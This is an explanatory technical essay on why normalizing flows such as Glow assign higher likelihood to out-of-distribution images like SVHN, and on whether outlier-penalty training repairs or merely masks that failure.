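Schirrmeister and colleagues trained Glow flows on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny Images and compared how the models ranked the same images by likelihood. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was above 0.96 for every pair of models. The model trained only on house numbers (SVHN) therefore ranked images in almost the same order as the model trained on animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10).

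Simple statistics account for much of this shared ranking. The researchers measured how much each pixel differs from the average of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, counted how common each difference is, and summed the logarithms of those frequencies across the image. The correlation between this score and the CIFAR-10 model's likelihood is above 0.83. A small Glow that processes separate 8 by 8 pixel patches reaches 0.95.

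They also mixed pairs of images using the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves. The waves' amplitudes describe how much coarse and fine variation the image has, and their phases largely determine where shapes appear. An image with the amplitudes of one picture and the phases of another looks like the second, but its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with the likelihood of the first and below 0.05 with that of the second.

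Little of the likelihood seems particular to CIFAR-10, judging by the same paper's bits-per-dimension figures. Glow trained on Tiny Images scores 3.41 on CIFAR-10 test images. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 scores 3.40, or 3.36 if it starts from the Tiny Images model. Specializing therefore gains at most 0.05 bits per dimension, or about 150 bits per image. But the Tiny Images model scores 2.34 on SVHN, so its log-likelihood is already about 3,300 bits per image higher for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 photographs, and a gain of 150 bits cannot close that gap.

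Architecture also affects detection. A standard convolutional Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, detects MNIST's handwritten digits with an AUROC of 15%. When Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced the convolutions with fully connected layers, which are not designed to focus on neighbouring pixels, AUROC rose to 81%. The new flow was also smaller and kept some layers at their random starting values, so convolution was not the only difference. It modelled clothing much worse, at 4.8 bits per dimension against 2.9. A worse density model can therefore be a better detector, so a rise in AUROC does not by itself show that a density has become more accurate.

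### Why coupling layers favour smooth images

Kirichenko and colleagues trace the preference for smooth images to the formula for a coupling layer. The layer replaces a pixel value x with (x + t)·exp(s), where t and s depend only on the pixels that the layer leaves unchanged. A larger s raises the volume term of the likelihood, but it also moves the output away from the centre of the Gaussian, into a region of lower density. When s is large, the output stays near the centre only if x + t is close to zero, so −t must be a good prediction of x.

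A single layer that feeds directly into a standard Gaussian shows how much accuracy is worth. Apart from a constant, the pixel value contributes

s − ½(x + t)² exp(2s)

to the log-likelihood. With the best s, this equals −log|x + t| − ½. Making the prediction error ten times smaller therefore adds log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats for every pixel value that the layer changes.

In the usual checkerboard arrangement, visible pixels surround each pixel to be predicted, so copying their colour works even on unfamiliar images. It works best in large patches of one colour.

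Removing the neighbours does not solve the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues built a flow whose layers predict the bottom half of an image from the top half, or the reverse. After training on images of clothing, its second and third layers still predicted halves of handwritten digits almost perfectly, which would be impossible from the visible half alone. They conclude that earlier layers encode information about one half in the other and later layers decode it, even for unfamiliar images. They call this co-adaptation.

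Changing the architecture can weaken both shortcuts without any outlier data. Forcing the information inside each coupling network through a narrow layer lowered the likelihood of digits to well below that of clothing, which stayed about the same. The change helped less on CelebA, where house numbers remained slightly more likely than faces.

### What the training set leaves open

A better fit to the training images would not necessarily rule out such solutions. Kirichenko and colleagues prove this by construction, starting from any density p with an upper bound:

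1. Draw a ball around each training image, and shrink the balls until together they hold at most half of the probability. Leave p unchanged inside them.
2. Draw small balls around the chosen outliers, with a total volume of 1/(2c).
3. Spread all the remaining probability evenly over the outlier balls. At least half is left, so the density there is at least ½ ÷ 1/(2c) = c.

The training score is unchanged, but the new density is zero outside the balls, including at nearly all held-out photographs. Evaluating it on a test set would therefore reveal the problem immediately.

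Zhang and colleagues give an example of an error that would be hard to detect on a test set. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million images, and a model moves one ten-thousandth of the probability to 100 outliers, split evenly. Each outlier then has a probability of 10⁻⁶, while each in-distribution image has 0.9999 × 10⁻⁶. The average log-likelihood of in-distribution images falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8156, but the model now gives every outlier a higher likelihood than any in-distribution image. Its samples would also look fine, because only one in 10,000 would be an outlier.

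The example depends on there being far fewer possible outliers than in-distribution images. This is plausible when the outliers are smooth images, since there are many more ways to draw a textured pattern than a plain one. In the extreme case of a single-colour image, the first pixel determines all the others.

### The last scale of Glow

An ordinary flow may already contain information that its total likelihood obscures. Glow processes a 32 by 32 pixel colour image at three scales. It sets aside half of the image's 3,072 values after the first scale and half of the rest after the second, leaving 768 for the third. The log-likelihood is the sum of one term from each scale.

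The last scale seems to hold most of the information about objects. Schirrmeister and colleagues combined the last-scale values of one image with the earlier-scale values of another and ran the network backwards. In their examples, the last scale alone determined what the image showed. They also held the last-scale values fixed and chose the others to maximize the likelihood. This blurred the fine detail and left only the overall shape.

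The contributions of the last scale also differ much more between models than the full likelihood does. Across Glow networks trained on different datasets, their average correlation is 0.26, compared with 0.99 for the full likelihood. The table shows how well each scale detects outliers in a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 without any outlier loss.

| Part of the log-likelihood | SVHN (AUROC) | CIFAR-100 (AUROC) | LSUN (AUROC) |
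|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 8.8% | 51.7% | 69.3% |
| First scale (16 × 16) | 7.0% | 50.7% | 70.3% |
| Second scale (8 × 8) | 13.5% | 53.5% | 56.5% |
| Last scale (4 × 4) | 92.9% | 60.0% | 82.8% |

The last scale detects house numbers well without training on any outliers, but the larger contributions of the first two scales outweigh it in the total. It is much weaker on CIFAR-100, which requires telling the objects themselves apart. On brain scans, where the outliers came from other types of MRI image, its AUROC was only 59.2%, against 53.3% for the total.

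Kirichenko and colleagues found another sign that a flow can learn more about content than its likelihood suggests. They used a RealNVP trained on faces to encode pictures of house numbers and other objects, then replaced the latent values for the centre of each picture with random ones. Running the flow backwards produced a face in the centre and left the rest of the picture almost unchanged.

### The case that the penalty hides the failure

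If the last scale can already reject house numbers, a penalty could correct the ranking just by increasing that scale's influence on the total likelihood, while the early scales continued to assign higher likelihood to smoother images. The next table compares the total likelihood with the last scale's contribution after each kind of training, again for Glow on CIFAR-10.

| Outlier loss | SVHN, total | SVHN, last scale | CIFAR-100, total | CIFAR-100, last scale | LSUN, total | LSUN, last scale |
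|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 92.9% | 51.7% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 82.8% |
| Margin | 84.2% | 84.2% | 72.3% | 71.7% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sigmoid | 95.5% | 96.4% | 84.9% | 85.4% | 94.9% | 95.1% |

After outlier training, the two scores have almost the same AUROC on every test set. This may be because the last scale now dominates the total. The penalty could cause this by pushing the last scale's contribution for outliers so low that the early scales no longer affect the ranking. This explanation would also fit the log-likelihoods of minus infinity that the researchers got with the sigmoid loss.

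The figures don't prove which scales the signal comes from. The early scales might have learned to reject the same images, and two scores can have equal AUROCs while ranking individual images differently. Schirrmeister and colleagues do not report how much each scale contributes after outlier training.

The penalty did more than uncover an existing signal. With the sigmoid loss, the last scale's AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose from 60.0% to 85.4%, so it must have learned something new from the auxiliary images. But with the margin loss, the last scale's AUROC on SVHN fell from 92.9% to 84.2%. The last scale of an ordinary Glow detects SVHN better than the total likelihood of a Glow trained with the margin loss.

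The flow may learn much the same thing as a binary discriminator. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained such a discriminator against Tiny Images as a baseline. The next table compares its AUROC with that of the last scale of a Glow trained with the sigmoid loss.

| In-distribution data | Test outliers | Glow with sigmoid loss, last scale (density model) | Binary discriminator (classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
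| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.4% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 95.1% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 84.5% | 73% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 61.9% | 70% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 84.6% | 89% |

The averages are almost identical, at 84.7% for the flow and 84.5% for the classifier. Most of the flow's performance could therefore come from telling two collections apart, which does not require an accurate density. However, the flow does better than the classifier on SVHN and worse on the two CIFAR pairs, so the two do not behave identically.

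The narrow-set experiments also fit this explanation. After Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow against faces, it still gave house numbers about the same likelihood as photographs, as we would expect if the correction covered only faces.

### The case for repair

Zhang and colleagues attribute the likelihood's failure to estimation error. They consider it reasonable to assume that the true CIFAR-10 distribution would not produce an image of a house number even in infinitely many samples, though they acknowledge that nobody can test this. If they are right, the correct likelihood of such an image is zero, and lowering the likelihood the model assigns to it makes the density more accurate.

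More in-distribution data could in principle reduce the error, but maximum likelihood only weakly constrains where the density should be zero. It heavily penalizes a model for giving a real image no probability, but hardly at all for spreading a little probability elsewhere. With limited data, it therefore favours distributions that are too broad. A penalty on outliers adds the missing constraint by discouraging the model from assigning probability to unrelated images.

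Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the penalty lowers the likelihood of in-distribution data. They trained PixelCNN++ on Fashion-MNIST five times with a penalty on MNIST digits and five times without it, then measured the log-likelihood of held-out clothing images.

| Training | Held-out log-likelihood | AUROC on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −1,550 ± 6 | 9.7% |
| With the outlier penalty | −1,562 ± 7 | 100.0% |

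The penalty reversed the ranking completely at a cost of 12 nats, or about 0.02 bits per dimension if the figures use natural logarithms. The architecture can therefore represent densities that fit clothing nearly as well and also reject digits, but ordinary training does not find them. (The printed formula takes the minimum of an outlier's log-likelihood and the threshold c. That would leave the most likely outliers unpenalized, so anyone reimplementing it should use the maximum.)

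This is the best evidence for repair, but the training and test outliers were both MNIST digits. A model that had only learned to reject digits could produce the same two rows as one that had learned a more accurate density. A third dataset would help distinguish them, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one for this model.

If the penalty repairs the likelihood, the true density should also remain the best solution. Subtracting log-likelihoods pushes the model towards the positive part of p − q, where p is the in-distribution density and q the auxiliary one. If no image can come from both, as is presumably the case for clothing and digits, that target is p itself. The margin and sigmoid losses are also compatible with p in that case, because they are zero for an outlier with zero likelihood. Tiny Images and CIFAR-10 overlap, so the penalty can pull the model away from p there, especially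 for unusual photographs that are more common in the auxiliary set.

When distributions overlap, better detection can require a less accurate density. Zhang and colleagues showed this by treating a pretrained Glow as the true distribution and training a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model was less accurate, at 3.67 bits per dimension against the first model's 3.45, but it detected CelebA faces better, with an AUROC of 98% against 96%. Its errors lowered the likelihood of faces more than they lowered the likelihood of the samples.

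Wang and colleagues ran a related test. They generated 80,000 training images with a variational autoencoder whose density they could approximate, and made outliers by setting half of its latent values to zero. The autoencoder gave these outliers higher likelihoods than ordinary samples. An energy-based model trained on the images gave the two groups heavily overlapping densities, so it underestimated the difference. A penalty that pushed the outliers' densities below those of ordinary samples would have improved detection but made the model's density even less accurate.

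### Is density the right target?

Both sides of this argument assume that a correct density would make a good outlier score. Wang and colleagues question this by testing a model's prediction errors instead of its likelihood. They subtract the model's prediction, based on earlier values, from each pixel value and then check whether the errors are correlated. The errors should be uncorrelated for in-distribution images but show visible structure for unfamiliar ones.

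| Model trained on CIFAR-10 | Score | CelebA (AUROC) | SVHN (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | Likelihood | 88% | 16% |
| PixelCNN++ | Correlation of errors | 97% | 83% |
| Multivariate Gaussian | Likelihood | 77% | 2% |
| Multivariate Gaussian | Correlation of errors | 67% | 95% |

PixelCNN++ can thus detect house numbers without any outlier training if the score is something other than its likelihood. Wang and colleagues conclude that when a likelihood test fails, the model itself is not necessarily bad.

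However, the success of another test does not show that the model is good. A multivariate Gaussian is a very poor model of photographs, yet the same test scores 95% with one. Wang and colleagues recognize that this makes the benchmark suspect, because the datasets must differ in simple, low-level ways. They therefore tried CIFAR-10 against the CIFAR-100 classes with clearly different content. The test reached only 58% on this pair with PixelCNN++. It reached 84% when applied to the reconstruction errors of a variational autoencoder, while a likelihood test on the same errors reached 51%, which is close to guessing.

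Typicality, the idea behind this work, has its own problems. Zhang and colleagues consider a sequence of independent events, each with a 75% chance of success. In 100 trials, the single most likely sequence is 100 successes, but it is not in the typical set, which contains sequences with about 75 successes. The all-success sequence is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as likely as any particular sequence with exactly 75. Replacing one of those sequences with the all-success sequence gives an equally small set with slightly higher probability, so it is hard to see why only the typical set should define what is normal. Zhang and colleagues suggest that typicality tests work because they compensate for the model's errors.

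Li and colleagues made a more general objection in 2025. The probability that an input is an outlier depends on the ratio of the outlier density to the in-distribution density, and neither density alone determines that ratio. In their example, the in-distribution data come from N(0, 1), the outliers from N(2, 1), and the model is N(μ, 1), so training can change only its mean. The next table shows what happens when the training objective subtracts the outliers' log-likelihood, multiplied by a weight.

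| Weight on the outliers | Best μ | Loss of in-distribution log-likelihood | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 85.5% |
| 1/3 | −1 | 0.5 nats | 91.9% |
| 1/2 | −2 | 2 nats | 92.1% |

With no weight on the outliers, the model's density is exactly right, but the model also flags in-distribution points far to the left, where outliers are rare. Moving the mean to the left improves detection by making the density wrong. A more flexible model would not have to shift its whole distribution, but the example shows that an outlier penalty can work as intended without repairing the likelihood.

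In larger models too, a better fit does not always mean better outlier detection. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to the features of an ImageNet classifier, then gradually replaced the fitted covariances with a generic one. At every step, the fit worsened and detection improved. They also trained RealNVP flows of different sizes on CelebA, and the flows that assigned higher likelihoods to faces were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. None of these models was trained with an outlier penalty.

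### Densities change when the data are re-encoded

Le Lan and Dinh argued in 2020 that even a perfect density model cannot guarantee outlier detection, because the ranking of points by density depends on how the data are encoded. As Zhang and colleagues summarize it, an invertible transformation of a continuous variable can arbitrarily reorder points of positive density.

Suppose a measurement has a density of 0.8 between 0 and 1, and 0.2 between 1 and 2. Stretching the first interval to ten times its length preserves all the information but lowers the density there to 0.08, so measurements from the second interval now rank as more normal. For images, switching from a linear to a logarithmic brightness scale could similarly change the order of dark and bright pictures.

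Zhang and colleagues reply that a point the true distribution can never produce has zero density in any encoding, so it always ranks below real data. If house numbers really are impossible under the CIFAR-10 distribution, the argument does not apply to a perfect density, but it still applies to a trained flow, which gives every image some density.

Re-encoding also cannot explain every reversal. PixelCNN++ assigns probabilities to images with a finite number of intensity levels, and renaming those levels does not change an image's probability. The model still assigns higher probability to images of house numbers than to photographs, so its failure has another cause.

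The effect of re-encoding also depends on the penalty. Re-encoding multiplies p and q by the same factor at each point. This factor cancels in the ratio p/q, as Li and colleagues note, but not in the difference p − q. A flow trained by subtraction therefore still depends on the encoding wherever its ideal density is positive, while a perfect discriminator does not.

### Flows on pretrained features

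Training a flow on features from another network also changes the encoding, but it discards information. If that information includes fine texture, the flow can no longer assign images higher likelihood for being smooth. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP on features from EfficientNet, a classifier that turns each image into 1,792 numbers. This raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN to 73.3%, and the other five pairings of CIFAR-10, CelebA and SVHN all reached at least 99.9%. The features have more than half as many dimensions as the pixels, so the smaller space is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

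Using features does not automatically correct the ranking. Schmier and colleagues scored images by the distance between their MoCo features and the average CIFAR-10 features. This simple score had an AUROC of only 20.0% on SVHN, so it still ranked most house numbers as more normal than photographs. On the same features, the ordinary flow reached 65.4% and the contrastive flow reached 90.3%, so both the flow and the penalty helped.

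On an easier task, the features account for most of the detection performance. When Schmier and colleagues used one CIFAR-10 class as in-distribution data and the other nine as outliers, the distance score averaged 94.8%, the ordinary flow 95.2% and the contrastive flow just over 96%. Contrastive flows trained directly on pixels detect unseen outliers less well, so the penalty does not replace the features.

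These results don't show that anyone has repaired a likelihood over images. A feature density describes how common a set of features is, and many different images may share those features. MoCo was also trained on ImageNet, the auxiliary set, so the detector benefits from the outlier data in two ways.

### Measurements that would decide

Held-out likelihood and sample quality can show whether the penalty damages a density model. The PixelCNN++ experiment on clothing suggests that the damage can be small. Comparable figures for Glow trained against Tiny Images would be more informative, because that auxiliary set overlaps with the in-distribution data. Kirichenko and colleagues show samples from their ordinary flows and from flows with altered coupling layers, but not from the flows they trained against outliers.

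Neither measurement can show that the penalty repaired the likelihood. In the example with a million images and 100 outliers, completely reversing the ranking barely changes either one. A model could look equally good before and after the penalty whether or not its likelihoods for outliers had become accurate.

A more direct test would be to blur CIFAR-10 photographs step by step and record their likelihood under flows trained with and without the penalty. As detail disappears, the likelihood should rise under an ordinary flow but eventually fall under a repaired one, because heavily blurred photographs are not typical of CIFAR-10. The auxiliary set would have to exclude blurred and plain images, or the result would show only that the model had learned to reject them.

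The closest existing result comes from Schirrmeister and colleagues, who scored 120,000 Tiny Images with their CIFAR-10 Glow models and looked at the 12 rated most likely. Without an outlier loss, the top images were each a single colour, whereas with the loss most of them looked like CIFAR-10 images. This change is encouraging, but Tiny Images were also the auxiliary outliers, so the loss had directly penalized plain images of the same kind.

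Another experiment could show which part of the flow carries the signal. Schirrmeister and colleagues report promising preliminary results from freezing the first two scales of a Glow trained on Tiny Images and training only the last on in-distribution data. If adding the outlier loss to that set-up worked as well as training the whole network with it, the early scales would not need to change, and they could still assign higher likelihoods to smooth images.

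The most decisive test would use data with a known density, such as images generated from an existing model, as Zhang and colleagues did with Glow. Researchers could train a second model on these images with and without an outlier penalty, then compare its likelihoods with the true ones on several kinds of outlier not seen in training. If the penalty repairs the density, the errors should shrink on those unseen kinds too, whereas if it only adds a correction, they should shrink mainly on images that resemble the auxiliary set.
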